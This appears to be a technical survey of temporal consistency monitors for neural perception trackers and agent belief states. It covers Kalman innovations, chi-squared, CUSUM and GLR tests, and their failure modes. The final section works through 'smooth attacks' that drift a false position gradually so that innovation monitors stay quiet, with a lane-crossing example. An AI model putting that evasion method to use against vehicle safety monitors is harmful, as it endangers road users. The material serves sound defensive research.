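# Temporal consistency checks as runtime monitors for neural perception and agent beliefs

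## State estimates, predictions and the gap between them

A temporal consistency check tests whether a system's present output fits its earlier outputs and a model of how things change. The system predicts what it should observe next, compares the prediction with the actual observation, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than ordinary noise explains. Engineers have used such checks in navigation and target tracking for decades. Neural networks now handle much of the perception in cars and robots, and language models choose the actions of software agents. Researchers want to know whether the same comparison can serve as a runtime monitor for these newer systems, meaning a component that checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback.

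### One car, one camera

Suppose a camera films the car ahead. In each frame, a neural network called the detector draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around that car, treating every frame separately. A second program, the filter, keeps a state estimate, which is its current best guess of where the car is in the image and how fast it is moving, with a stated uncertainty. The filter uses this estimate to predict where the next box should be. The detector's next box is usually a few pixels away from that prediction.

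The most common filter is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and which soon found a place in the Apollo navigation computer. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, describe it as a cycle of two steps, predict and correct. For a single quantity, such as the horizontal position of the box's centre, the arithmetic is short. Let $\hat{x}_{k-1}$ be the estimate after the previous frame, $P_{k-1}$ its variance, and $d$ the distance the car should move between frames. The predict step is

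$$\bar{x}_k = \hat{x}_{k-1} + d, \qquad \bar{P}_k = P_{k-1} + Q.$$

The position moves forward and the uncertainty grows by $Q$, the process noise, which allows for the car not moving exactly as the model has it. The detector then supplies a measurement $z_k$ with noise variance $R$. The measurement minus the prediction is the innovation:

$$\nu_k = z_k - \bar{x}_k.$$

The update step corrects the prediction by a fraction of the innovation. That fraction is the gain, $K_k$:

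$$K_k = \frac{\bar{P}_k}{\bar{P}_k + R}, \qquad \hat{x}_k = \bar{x}_k + K_k\,\nu_k, \qquad P_k = (1-K_k)\,\bar{P}_k.$$

Suppose the last estimate was pixel 400 with variance 4, the car should shift 5 pixels per frame, $Q$ is 5 and $R$ is 16. The filter predicts pixel 405 with variance 9, and the gain is 9/25, or 0.36. If the detector puts the box at 410, the innovation is 5 and the new estimate is 406.8. The innovation has an expected variance of $\bar{P}_k + R = 25$, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so this gap is ordinary. A box at 440 would give an innovation of 35 pixels, which is seven standard deviations. Engineers usually square the innovation and divide by its expected variance to get the normalised innovation squared, which is 1 for the box at 410 and 49 for the box at 440. The threshold for an alarm comes from a chi-squared table.

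In a real tracker the filter also estimates velocity, and matrices replace the single numbers, but the gain works the same way. When measurement noise is small compared with the uncertainty of the prediction, the gain approaches one and the estimate follows the detector. When the prediction has very little uncertainty, the gain approaches zero and new measurements hardly change the estimate. Welch and Bishop illustrate this with a constant voltage of about −0.38 volts and fifty readings with a standard deviation of 0.1 volts. The estimate settles near the true value with the correct $R$, becomes smooth but slow to respond when $R$ is a hundred times too large, and follows the noise when $R$ is a hundred times too small.

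$Q$ and $R$ also affect how a monitor behaves, because they help determine the expected size of the innovation. If an engineer sets them too high, large gaps look normal, and if they are too low, the alarm goes off constantly. $R$ is easier to set, since an engineer can take sample measurements in advance. $Q$ is harder because the process often can't be observed directly. Welch and Bishop note that a poor motion model can still give acceptable results if one injects enough uncertainty through $Q$. That may suit estimation, but in a monitor the added uncertainty also hides errors.

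### From boxes to tracks

A street contains many cars, and a detection box does not identify which one is inside it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019), a paper on attacking tracking, describes the sequence that driving systems commonly use. Detection finds the objects in a frame. Association pairs each new box with an existing track, which is the stored history and current state estimate of one object. Tracking then runs a Kalman filter for each track. A prediction module extends the tracks several seconds into the future (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026) so that the planner can choose a path clear of them. Prediction relies on the tracker for each object's past states, from which the system estimates speed and lane position (*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026).

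*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes a very simple tracker, known as SORT. A neural detector supplies boxes around pedestrians. For each track, a Kalman filter predicts the next box by assuming constant velocity. The program then pairs predictions with detections to maximize their overlap, rejecting any pair that overlaps too little. The whole tracker runs 260 times a second on one processor core. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that constant velocity is a poor predictor of how people move, but it works here because the next frame comes so soon. The design has lasted, and *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) reviews five trackers of this family, including SORT.

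Detectors make mistakes in single frames, so trackers have rules for starting and ending tracks. A new track needs several detections before the system relies on it, which keeps out most one-off false boxes. An existing track ends after a set number of consecutive misses. SORT ends a track after one missed frame, but many other trackers allow many more. During those misses, the filter keeps predicting without correction, so a car briefly hidden behind a lamp post keeps its track.

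The limit on how long a tracker keeps a lost track varies a good deal. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) extended SORT by also comparing the appearance of objects, which let the tracker keep lost tracks for much longer. The *multi_object_tracker* in Autoware, an open-source driving system, sets its limit in seconds.

| Tracker | Track becomes established after | Track ends after |
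|---|---|---|
| SORT (Bewley and colleagues) | a probationary period | 1 missed frame |
| SORT with appearance (Wojke and colleagues) | 3 consecutive frames | more than 30 missed frames |
| Common set-up at 30 frames per second (Jia and colleagues) | 6 frames (0.2 seconds) | 60 frames (2 seconds) |
| Autoware | 3 measurements for pedestrians and two-wheelers, in an older version | 1 second |

Many trackers also contain a gate, a threshold on the innovation beyond which they reject a measurement. Wojke and colleagues set theirs to admit 95% of genuine matches. Autoware also applies gates for distance and object size, with different limits for each class of object. A gate is already a temporal consistency check, but trackers use it to decide which boxes can match a track and don't report the rejections. A rejected box may start a tentative track, which Autoware by default does not pass on to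 the rest of the vehicle, while the old track continues on predictions alone. To turn the gate into a monitor, an engineer has to record the rejections and decide how the system should respond to them.

All this assumes that the monitor has a position and a velocity to compare. Modular systems provide both. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), their interfaces often carry little else, and errors build up from one stage to the next. Newer end-to-end systems train the stages together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that these systems still have internal structure, though training now shapes it around the final driving behaviour. Systems that work on learned representations often lack a simple state description or need a purpose-built perception module to produce one, according to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*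 (2026). A monitor for them needs either that module or a way to compare the representations directly.

### What an alarm may mean

In the earlier example, the filter predicted the box at pixel 405, but it appeared at pixel 440. At least four explanations are consistent with this innovation of 35 pixels.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard vocabulary. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of the error. For example, a loose camera mount may shift the image, so that the perception system puts a bounding box in the wrong place and the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that is not there. The loose mount is the fault, the misplaced box is the error, and the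 braking is the failure.

A sensor fault is a defect in the camera, its mounting or its data link. A perception error can occur even when all of these work properly. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, stress that a neural network with no software or hardware defect can still give a wrong answer on an input unlike its training data. They call this a fault too, in a broad sense of the word. Car-industry standards are divided in a similar way. ISO 26262 deals mostly with electronic systems, and ISO 21448 with risks from unexpected operating conditions. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list the forms a detection error can take: a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class or a wrong size.

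In an attack, someone causes the wrong output on purpose, for example with a printed patch on the back of a car. Avižienis and colleagues treat this as a malicious fault. Attacks are named separately here from accidental faults, such as a loose camera mount, because an attacker can study the monitor and choose a wrong output that passes it.

The remaining possibility is that the detector is right and the filter's motion model is wrong. The car ahead may have swerved, or a child may have run into the road, which would make the surprising measurement especially valuable.

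These cases call for different and sometimes opposite responses. After a sensor fault, the vehicle should rely on its other sensors. It should discard an isolated ghost box. After an attack, it should keep distrusting the affected channel even when the readings look normal again. But if the car ahead really did swerve, the system must not discard the measurement. Antonante and colleagues therefore separate fault detection (something is wrong) from fault identification (which component is wrong). A single innovation can help detect a fault, but their method compares the outputs of several modules to identify it.

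### Checks over time, across sensors and on a single input

A perception monitor cannot check the system's output against the true state, as monitors in many other systems can, because the true state, such as whether a pedestrian is there, is what the system has to estimate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that error detection at run time has to be indirect.

A temporal consistency check compares a detector's output with predictions from its earlier outputs, so it needs no second sensor. Its weakness is that the prediction and the measurement come from the same detector. Each update mixes part of the new measurement into the estimate, so a persistent error soon becomes part of the prediction.

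A check across sensors compares their outputs at the same moment, such as the bounding boxes from a camera and a laser scanner. The second sensor can provide independent evidence, meaning information about the same quantity that the fault or attacker does not affect. The evidence is less independent when the same condition affects both sensors, as heavy snow may.

A single-input check uses one image, or the network's internal activity while processing it, to test whether the input resembles the training data or whether the network's confidence is low. It can work on the first frame, but confidence scores are a weak basis for it. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned one digit a probability of at least 0.95.

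*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a system that combines two of these checks to find missed objects. It transfers each detection from one camera of a stereo pair to the other and checks that both images contain the object. It also treats a track that suddenly loses its detections as a possible miss.

### What a monitor must deliver

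A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per frame can still be useless. If a check gives a false alarm on one frame in a thousand, then at 30 frames per second each tracked object triggers one about every 33 seconds. With ten objects in view, there is one about every three seconds. No driver would tolerate this, and a vehicle that braked at each alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

The obvious remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row, but this delays the alarm. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a perception system running at 10 frames per second that stops detecting an object. The car keeps moving until the monitor flags the failure, and if that takes too long, full braking can no longer prevent the collision. At 54 kilometres per hour, the car travels 7.5 metres during a five-frame delay.

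Rahman and colleagues list the usual responses to an alarm: hand control to a simpler but safer system, hand it to a human operator, or enter a fail-safe mode. All of these require advance warning. An alarm half a second before impact may be statistically correct but of no practical use to a human driver. Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on driving software in a simulator. In realistic scenarios, the alarms came early enough to stop the vehicle before an accident, and the computing time was typically below five milliseconds.

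### Belief states

Agents also act on estimates of things they cannot observe directly. Such an estimate is called a belief state. Strictly, this is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. When the distribution is a bell curve, a Kalman filter can represent it with just an estimate and a variance.

To illustrate the general case, suppose a robot in a corridor assigns probability 0.8 to being at location A and 0.2 to being at location B. According to its map, its camera should report a door with probability 0.1 at A and 0.9 at B. Before looking, the robot can compute the probability of a door report as 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If the camera does report a door, the probability of B rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The figure of 0.26 serves as the innovation, since it measures how surprising the observation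 was. A long run of very improbable observations would suggest that the map, the camera or the belief is wrong.

Language-model agents seldom keep such an explicit estimate. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) explain that a typical agent adds every action and observation to a running text, and that its belief about the situation is only implicit in how the model continues that text. In their example, a household agent receives an observation that lists a knife on the table but doesn't update its belief. It reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes off to search. Wang and colleagues have the agent write down what it expects, compare that with the observation in a "surprise signal", and then rewrite its belief, which is close to the Kalman cycle in words. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program keeps the probabilities and the language model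 only chooses actions.

A monitor can calculate how unlikely an observation was if the system's beliefs are explicit probabilities. If they are written as text, the monitor needs a judgement about whether two sentences conflict, and when the model that wrote the text also makes that judgement, it may repeat its mistake.

### Surprise and error

The value of these checks depends partly on whether a surprising change indicates an error. Often it does, but Wojke and colleagues found that unmodelled camera motion moves objects rapidly across the image and makes the filter's predictions a poor guide, even though the detections may be good. The predictions are also poor when a car really does swerve.

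The other question is whether the absence of surprise indicates correctness, and the early evidence is discouraging. In the same tests, the tracker turned occasional false detections on fixed parts of the scene into relatively stable, stationary tracks, which are easy to predict and so cause little surprise. Agents can also avoid the observations that would surprise them. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that meets several timeouts from an online service and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. The cause may have been a temporary limit on requests. But the agent stops calling the service, so it never receives an observation that contradicts its belief, and a monitor that compares predictions with observations finds no gap. How often do real errors produce a jump like the one to pixel 440, and how often do they remain consistent with predictions?

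## The statistical test on the gap, and how neural perception strains it

A chi-squared table gives the share of fault-free measurements whose normalised innovation squared (NIS) will exceed a chosen threshold. The table applies only under certain assumptions about the noise and the motion model, and neural detectors strain those assumptions.

### The test in several dimensions

A tracker usually measures several quantities at once, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a box, so the innovation is a vector. With $\bar{x}_k$ for the predicted state, $\bar{P}_k$ for its covariance and a matrix $H$ that picks out the measured quantities, the formulas become

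$$\nu_k = z_k - H\bar{x}_k, \qquad S_k = H\bar{P}_kH^\top + R, \qquad \mathrm{NIS}_k = \nu_k^\top S_k^{-1}\nu_k.$$

$S_k$ is the expected covariance of the innovation, so the same pixel error can count more in one direction than in another. Suppose the expected standard deviation is 5 pixels horizontally and 2 pixels vertically, with no correlation between them. A box that is 6 pixels off in both directions has an NIS of 36/25 + 36/4, or 10.44. The 5% threshold for two measured quantities is 5.991, so the monitor flags this box, mostly because of the vertical error.

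*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) lists the conditions under which the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution. The motion and measurement models must be correct, and the filter's covariances must match the true ones. The noise must be Gaussian (bell-shaped), have zero mean, and be independent over time. The innovation is then Gaussian with covariance $S_k$, and multiplying it by $S_k^{-1/2}$ gives $m$ independent standard normal variables, where $m$ is the number of measured quantities. The NIS is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom and has mean $m$.

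Under the same conditions, the innovations have zero mean and no correlation in time, which is called whiteness, because the prediction already uses all the information in the past measurements. If the innovations averaged two pixels to the right, adding two pixels to each prediction would improve it. If one innovation helped to predict the next, the filter could use it to improve the next prediction. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) uses whiteness to tell right models from wrong ones, since a filter with the wrong model produces innovations that are not white.

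The NIS needs only the measurements, so a vehicle can compute it on the road. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with the normalised estimation error squared, which requires the true state and therefore a simulator or an external reference system. A normal NIS does not guarantee a good estimate. In simulations by Or, the estimation error stayed larger than the filter's stated uncertainty implied, even after a correction brought the average NIS close to its proper value.

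### Two hundred tests a second

For one measured quantity, a threshold of 3.841 corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, and 5% of fault-free measurements exceed it. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so alarms will occur regularly even in normal operation, as *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out. The engineer sets their rate by choosing the threshold. Testing twenty tracks at 10 Hz means 200 tests a second, so a threshold of 3.841 produces ten false alarms a second, or 36,000 an hour.

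To bring this down to one false flag an hour, the monitor can raise a false flag only once in 720,000 tests, which takes a threshold of about 23, or 4.8 standard deviations. If a fault makes a box jump by three standard deviations, the monitor catches the jump about 85% of the time at the first threshold, missing it only when noise cancels enough of it. At the stricter threshold, it catches only about 3% of such jumps, because noise has to add another 1.8 standard deviations in the same direction. A jump of seven standard deviations, like the one to pixel 440 in the earlier example, would still trigger the stricter alarm about 98% of the time.

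### Adding up evidence over time

Combining several frames can improve this trade-off. The right way to combine them depends on the kind of change.

One option is to average the innovations over a sliding window. Fioravanti, Mazzá and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables*, take the mean innovation $\bar{\nu}_k$ over the last $M$ steps and compute

$$T_k = M\,\bar{\nu}_k^\top S_k^{-1}\bar{\nu}_k.$$

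In normal operation, positive and negative innovations mostly cancel, and $T_k$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. A persistent bias accumulates over the window. With the threshold at 3.841, a bias of one standard deviation triggers the alarm in 17% of single frames but in more than 99% of 25-frame windows.

Averaging the NIS itself suits detecting a different change, where the errors grow or shrink overall but still scatter evenly around zero. The sum of $N$ independent NIS values follows a chi-squared distribution with $Nm$ degrees of freedom. For one quantity over 50 frames, 95% of averages should lie between 0.65 and 1.43. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) interprets an average above one as a sign of an overconfident filter or a significant bias, and an average below one as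 a sign of an overcautious filter.

A window has a fixed length, which the engineer must choose without knowing how long a fault will last. CUSUM avoids this by keeping two running sums of the standardised innovation $y_i = \nu_i/\sqrt{S_i}$, one for each direction:

$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - k), \qquad C_i^- = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - y_i - k).$$

An alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects that shift faster on average.

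CUSUM works best on small shifts that persist. With $k = 0.5$, a standard approximation gives an $h$ of about 12 for one false alarm an hour across the twenty tracks. A lasting shift of one standard deviation then triggers the alarm after about 25 frames, or 2.5 seconds. The single-frame test with a threshold of 23 would take about 25 minutes on average to detect the same shift. But an isolated jump of seven standard deviations adds only 6.5 to the sum and would not normally trigger a CUSUM alarm, so a monitor needs both tests.

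CUSUM assumes that the shift in the innovations stays constant. In a Kalman filter the shift often fades, because each update moves the prediction towards the faulty measurement. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test accounts for this fading. *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps* (Willsky and Jones, 1976) develops the test for systems whose state jumps by an unknown amount at an unknown time, for example when a component fails or a vehicle manoeuvres abruptly.

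As Willsky describes the method, a single filter runs on the assumption that nothing has changed. For each type of change, the engineer computes in advance a signature $\rho_j(\theta)$, which is the effect on the innovation at time $j$ of a change of size one that began at time $\theta$. The test then measures how well the actual innovations match the signature:

$$\ell_k(\theta) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j=\theta}^{k}\rho_j(\theta)^\top S_j^{-1}\nu_j\right)^2}{\sum_{j=\theta}^{k}\rho_j(\theta)^\top S_j^{-1}\rho_j(\theta)}.$$

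If nothing has changed, each $\ell_k(\theta)$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The test takes the largest value over the possible start times and types of change and compares it with a threshold. Willsky limits the computation by searching only a sliding window of recent start times. He notes that designers often require the value to stay above the threshold for a while to reduce false alarms from spurious events.

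GLR is best at detecting changes whose signature is known. Suppose the filter's gain is 0.36 and the detector suddenly places every box 15 pixels too far right. The first innovation shifts by 15 pixels, and the next ones by 9.6, 6.1 and 3.9, because each update removes 36% of the remaining gap. The signature starts 1, 0.64, 0.41, 0.26, and GLR gives the early frames the most weight. Even so, the later frames together add less evidence than the first. If 15 pixels is three standard deviations, GLR with a threshold of 23 and the correct start time catches the offset about 18% of the time, compared with 3% for a single frame. A slow drift that the filter follows from the start is even harder to detect.

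### Where neural detectors break the assumptions

The false-alarm rates above assume Gaussian noise with a known variance, no dependence between frames, and a correct motion model. The table below shows the single-frame false flags for the twenty tracks, recalculated with one assumption failing at a time.

| Condition | Threshold 3.841 | Threshold 23 |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 10 a second | 1 an hour |
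| Detector errors persist (correlation of 0.9 between frames) | 0.5 a second | almost none |
| Half the cars are near and half far, but the filter uses one average variance | 14 a second | about 95 an hour |
| Innovations have heavy tails (Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom) | 10 a second | about 1,700 an hour |
| The motion model shifts every innovation by one standard deviation | 34 a second | about 47 an hour |

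A network that misjudges a car's position in one frame will often make a similar error in the next, because the two images are nearly the same. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes simulators that predict each frame's error from the previous frame's.

When detector errors persist over time, the monitor can raise fewer alarms even as the estimate gets worse. In the earlier example, with $Q = 5$, $R = 16$ and the filter's gain settled at 0.42, independent errors give an innovation variance of 27.8 and an estimate error variance of 6.8. If successive detector errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the innovation variance falls to 11.7 and the estimate's error variance rises to 16.1, because the filter follows the detector's errors. The correlation between successive innovations also rises from zero to about 0.55, so a whiteness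 test could reveal a problem that a test of the innovation's size would miss.

A network may also detect an object only sporadically over a short video in which the input hardly changes, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns. A frame without a detection has no innovation, so the NIS cannot register it and the monitor has to count misses separately. In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection frequency did.

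According to *PEM* (2023), a study of perception error models, errors depend on an object's position relative to the vehicle, its size and type, and whether something hides it. Yet *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that engineers commonly set the measurement variance to a fixed value, the detector's mean squared error on a training set. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) estimates the variance in a similar way, but uses only detections within two metres of the true object, which excludes larger errors.

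For the table, near cars have a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels and far cars 6.6, which gives an average variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Nearly all the false flags come from the far cars. The test is too lenient for near cars, because an error of six of their own standard deviations counts as only three.

In *World Model Online Evaluation*, a master's thesis written with the driving-software company Zenseact, Dalevi and Sjöberg (2026) found that a learned perception system made large errors more often than Gaussian noise would produce. They modelled the noise with a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the innovations follow this distribution with the expected variance, they exceed 3.841 almost exactly as often as Gaussian innovations do, so an engineer who checked the false-alarm rate at that threshold would find nothing wrong. However, they would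 exceed 23 about 1,700 times as often as Gaussian innovations.

Restoring the rate of one false flag an hour would require a threshold of about 1,000, which corresponds to 32 standard deviations. In the pixel example, a box could then jump 150 pixels without triggering an alarm. The exact threshold is unreliable because it extrapolates a distribution chosen for ordinary data to one-in-720,000 events, but it shows that the threshold depends heavily on errors too rare to appear in a small test set.

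The filter's motion model is only approximate. *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025) found that a filter that adapts to changes in objects' motion tracked them better than the standard Kalman filter across several detectors and datasets. When a car brakes steadily and the filter assumes constant velocity, the innovations all shift in the same direction. Windowed averages and CUSUM are designed to detect such shifts, so they raise false alarms too. If successive innovations have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation fades over longer gaps, the false-alarm rate of a long-window average rises from 5% to about 26%.

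Willsky lists both sensor failures and manoeuvring vehicles among the uses of GLR. The test can tell them apart if their effects on the innovations differ enough. After a sudden detector offset, the innovations are largest at first and then shrink, while after a vehicle starts braking they build up over several frames.

### Noise settings that hide faults

An engineer might increase $Q$ and $R$ to reduce false alarms. In a single-frame test, quadrupling $S$ divides every NIS by four. With the threshold still at 3.841, the twenty tracks would produce about 64 false flags an hour instead of 36,000, but the test would catch only 18% of three-sigma jumps instead of 85%.

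Increasing $Q$ also raises the gain, which makes detection harder still. At a gain of 0.8, only 20% of an offset remains in the second innovation, compared with 64% at a gain of 0.36. This leaves little signal in later frames for methods that combine frames. Willsky describes a related effect in systems that run one filter for each hypothesis, such as a healthy sensor and a biased one. Larger innovation covariances make the hypotheses harder to tell apart.

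Some filters make this adjustment automatically. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) describes a radio-positioning filter that rescales $Q$ and $R$ by a factor between 0.5 and 2 whenever the average NIS drifts from its expected value. This helps when the radio channel becomes noisier, but a fault that raised the average would trigger the same adjustment, making the fault harder to detect. Dalevi and Sjöberg decided against adaptive covariances because very noisy measurements might come to count as normal.

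Automatic tuning can err in the opposite direction when the tracker has a gate. The gate removes the largest innovations, so the remaining ones look smaller than they should. For two measured quantities and a 95% gate, Or calculates that the average accepted NIS is 1.685 instead of 2. If the tracker also picks the closest of two independent candidates inside the gate, the average drops to 0.91. In 1,200 simulated runs, a tuning rule that ignored the gate settled on a noise scale of 0.797 instead of the true value of 1. The gate then tightened and rejected more valid measurements. Correcting the NIS for the gate brought the scale to 1.04. A monitor can avoid the problem by computing the NIS before the gate rejects anything.

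### Setting the threshold from data

If the chi-squared table is unreliable, the engineer can set the threshold from recorded data. When the noise is correlated or non-Gaussian, Fioravanti and colleagues recommend either doing this or removing the correlation first. Dalevi and Sjöberg set their threshold at a chosen percentile of the inconsistency scores in their tuning data. They wanted to find useful training examples, and a false flag does little harm there. A safety alarm needs a much higher percentile. An hour of driving with twenty tracks contains, on average, one score beyond the one-in-720,000 level, so a reliable estimate requires many hours of recordings. Any unnoticed errors in those recordings are treated as normal and raise the threshold.

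Conformal prediction bounds the false-alarm rate without assuming a particular noise distribution. The engineer sorts the scores of $n$ fault-free calibration cases from lowest to highest and, for a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, uses the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. The score of a new fault-free case then exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$ if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

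Successive frames of one track are not exchangeable, so one solution is to treat each drive as a single case and score it by its highest NIS. With 99 recorded drives, the highest score among them is a threshold that a new drive exceeds with a probability of at most 1%. But the guarantee applies to drives on average, so most of the false alarms may still occur in heavy rain, and it no longer holds if the vehicle moves to a new city or receives a new detector. It also covers only false alarms, and with heavy-tailed noise the threshold may be so high that few real errors reach it.

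A learned noise model instead changes $S$ from frame to frame. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* proposes using the detector's own reported uncertainty as the measurement noise, and *UTrack* (2024) builds a tracker on the same idea. This could correct for distance and occlusion if the detector's uncertainty is accurate. If a box is 15 pixels off and the detector reports a standard deviation of 15 pixels, the NIS stays around 1, so the monitor should also check for high reported uncertainty. If the detector is confident and wrong, the first jump produces a large NIS. But the small reported variance also raises the gain, so the filter absorbs the error into its estimate within a frame or two.

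Heavy-tailed errors need a different noise distribution. *Variational Bayes for robust radar single object tracking* (2022) replaces the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution to allow for unexpected movements, and in simulations its filter coped better with errors in the noise model. A monitor based on such a filter would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also rate a large fault as less improbable.

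### Change detection for neural filters

Some newer filters contain neural networks themselves. KalmanNet keeps the predict and correct steps but uses a network to compute the gain, so it does not need the noise statistics. It also provides no innovation covariance, so the NIS cannot be computed. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network, CPDNet, to monitor the first.

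CPDNet takes the sizes of the most recent innovations, compressed to a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs a score on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues first train KalmanNet on data with stable noise. They then run KalmanNet on data in which the noise changes partway through, and train CPDNet to predict KalmanNet's actual error from the innovations. Predicting the error is close to what a monitor ideally does, but it requires training data with known true states and examples of the relevant changes.

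The first tests used simulated one-dimensional motion with a single change per sequence. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the process noise by 100 to 500 or the measurement noise by 1.2 to 1.5, and also tried gradual changes and small errors in the model. The mean squared difference between CPDNet's score and the actual error score was between about 0.002 and 0.016. These differences are small, but they cannot be converted into false alarms per hour. They describe the score as a heuristic, not a probability, and acknowledge that CPDNet may miss a drift that takes much longer than its window.

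When the score passes a threshold, the system retrains KalmanNet during operation to make the innovations smaller. In one test where the process noise changed without warning, the retrained filter reached a position error of −8.71 decibels, compared with −5.33 for the unadapted KalmanNet and −4.76 for an ordinary Kalman filter (lower is better). Retraining is useful when the environment has changed, but after a sensor fault it could shrink the innovations without correcting the estimate, much as an adaptive covariance does. A safety monitor would therefore need to report the high score before retraining begins.

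*TRIM* (2026) instead monitors the detector's internal activity over several frames to find missed objects, which produce no innovation. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it distinguished failures better than a comparable single-frame monitor, and most of the improvement came from adding one earlier frame. But at the setting that caught 95% of failures, the strongest version also raised an alarm on 76% of frames without a failure. *TRIM* recommends using the output alongside other evidence, not as an alarm by itself.

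## What consistency checks cannot detect: the theory of smooth attacks

A sudden detector offset is easiest to detect in the first innovation. An attacker can avoid this by starting with a tiny error and increasing it gradually. In such a smooth attack, the innovation can stay small while the estimate follows the false measurements far from the truth.

### How a filter follows a false drift

Take a filter that estimates only position, with a fixed gain $K$, and suppose the reported position drifts away from the true one by an extra distance $r$ in every step. The update removes a fraction $K$ of the current innovation, and the drift then adds $r$ before the next measurement. Leaving noise aside,

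$$\nu_{k+1} = (1-K)\,\nu_k + r.$$

The innovation stops growing when $K\nu = r$, so it settles at $r/K$. With the gain of 0.36 from the earlier example and a drift of one pixel per frame, the first three innovations are 1, 1.64 and 2.05 pixels, and they level off at about 2.8. The expected standard deviation is 5 pixels, so a single-frame test does not flag them. Yet at 30 frames per second, the box moves 30 pixels further from the truth every second. The innovation never returns to zero, so a test that averages it over 25 frames catches this drift about 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate.

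Most trackers also estimate velocity, and this removes the lasting trace. The alpha-beta filter is a simplified Kalman filter with two fixed gains, $\alpha$ for position and $\beta$ for velocity. With a time step $T$, it computes

$$\bar{x}_k = \hat{x}_{k-1} + T\hat{v}_{k-1}, \qquad \hat{x}_k = \bar{x}_k + \alpha\nu_k, \qquad \hat{v}_k = \hat{v}_{k-1} + \frac{\beta}{T}\,\nu_k.$$

If the false position drifts at a constant speed, any remaining innovation keeps changing the velocity estimate until the estimate includes the drift. The innovation therefore settles at zero. If the false position accelerates at a constant rate $a$, the velocity estimate has to rise by $aT$ in each step to keep up. The innovation supplies that rise, so $\beta\nu/T = aT$, which gives

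$$\nu = \frac{aT^2}{\beta}.$$

Even a large acceleration can leave a filter of this kind with a tracking error smaller than the sensor noise. Serakos notes in *A Kalman Filter for Tracking Constant Thrust Theater Ballistic Missiles* that an alpha-beta filter has a constant error under constant acceleration and diverges when the acceleration keeps rising. He simulated a missile whose acceleration rose to about eight times gravity before its engine burned out. With four measurements a second, the gap between measured and estimated position at burnout was 389 metres. This was too large for accurate tracking but smaller than the radar noise's standard deviation of 500 metres.

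### Across a lane in 2.6 seconds

Suppose a camera measures the sideways position of a car ahead ten times a second. The tracker uses $\beta = 0.1$, and the innovation has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The car stays in its lane, but an attacker makes its reported position accelerate sideways at 1 m/s². The innovation settles at

$$\frac{1 \times 0.1^2}{0.1} = 0.1 \text{ metres},$$

or a fifth of a standard deviation. The false displacement after $t$ seconds is $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so the car appears to cross a 3.5-metre lane in $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, seconds.

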